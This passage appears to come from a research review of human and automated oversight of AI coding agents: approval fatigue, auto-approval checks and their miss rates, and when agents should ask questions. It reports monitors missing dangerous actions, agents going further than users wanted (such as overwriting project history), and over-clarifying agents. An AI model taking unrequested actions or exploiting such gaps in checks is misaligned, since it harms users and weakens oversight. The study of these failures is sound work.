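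The people who set their own rules put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other two groups.

Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment does not test what happens after hundreds of requests. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. Of those who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call Yan counted as unrequested.

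*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the longer run by comparing an agent that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends 500. When the model accounts for fatigue, the agent that asks more can be less safe, and the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. The study did not test people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a filter could miss and still help. If people deny 17% of dangerous commands when requests are few and 5% when they are many, a filter that asks about only a few commands would need to include just 30% of the dangerous ones to stop as many as asking about everything. But even with a perfect filter, people would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands, unless rarer requests also made them read more carefully.

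### Automated approval checks

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second AI that decides most approval requests for the user. In Anthropic's version, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding.

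| | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (from 10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (from 52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second look reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, it avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile only if that action does less harm than the needless blocks would have. Each needless block does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The agent stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

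The check missed 9 of only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a higher miss rate.

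The agent's own confidence does not affect whether the automated check approves a command. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that a persuasive explanation cannot get a bad command approved. The company concedes that the check is arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action, and it recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

OpenAI's Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues described in April 2026, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. It approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it and caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

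Evidence from real use also favours automated checks, but less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also excluded unflagged sessions.

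### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Permission requests usually follow fixed rules, but an agent can also stop because it is unsure what to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. The increase suggests the agent has some sense of when it is likely to need help, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

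When the agent stopped itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of its stops were to request approval. Of the interruptions by people, 32% were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Some of these probably supplied information the agent should have asked for. But fewer interruptions would not prove that the agent asks when it should, because users also interrupt less when they aren't watching.

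People's habits changed with experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the changes as a move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This may be effective for work that people can undo, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent out private data.

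Other explanations are possible. Someone who has used Claude Code for 750 sessions is a heavy user and may have worked this way from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and users who no longer see approval requests have to interrupt an action to stop it, because they can't deny it beforehand. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

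Anthropic argues against laws that would require humans to approve every action, because it expects such requirements to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells the agent, but the approval rates and the study of testers support its concern.

### When an agent should ask

An agent can also ask a question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tasks that required software tools.

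| When the agent received the missing information | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the work, because by then the agent had already built on a wrong assumption. Information about the data source lost its value more gradually. Agents that received it near the end did worse than those that never received it, though the samples were small.

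The researchers also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask questions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Every task had a gap in its instructions, so asking in half of the sessions is not obviously excessive, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Timing was a clearer problem, because the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, too late to be much use if the goal was unclear.

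*SWE-Clar* (2026), which tested coding agents on incomplete client requirements, also found that asking questions before starting worked better than asking during the work. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it settled its questions before coding, and on seven only when it could keep asking as it worked. For a second model, the counts were 29 and three.

Early checks can also save people time. In the experiment for *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised simulated agents that were right on 87.5% to 93% of steps, depending on the task. They checked the work either only at the end or also at earlier points, calculated with a mathematical model to minimise total time. The extra checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came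 in the middle, and increased the time by 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review. But six of every seven trials contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with a more accurate agent.

An agent that doesn't ask leaves people to find its mistakes themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the available checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

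Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but only briefly. Right after a task in which the code visibly failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11, though only six people were in that situation. After participants saw their results halfway through the session, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have made them more careful, but practice could explain some of the improvement.

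An agent can learn to ask fewer needless questions without missing more of the necessary ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives agents tasks with obstacles, such as missing or contradictory information, that they discover only as they work. Its score combines the share of their questions that address an obstacle (precision) with the share of obstacles they ask about (recall). When the researchers trained a model on a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. The improvement carried over to other kinds of work, which suggests that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone.

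The decision to ask becomes harder when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records for missing information, continue with other work or ask. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

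pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 80% and α is 50%, the first search has a 40% chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, so asking gradually becomes the better choice. But when an agent should ask does not depend only on its uncertainty. An agent with other work may be right to ask earlier, because it can continue while it waits for an answer, so frequent questions do not prove that an agent is underconfident.

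The best order for answering questions also depends on which other agents are waiting. In 864 cases simulated by Wang and colleagues, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Their model includes the costs of interrupting the person and of answering, but it assumes that every answer is correct, so it leaves out approval fatigue.
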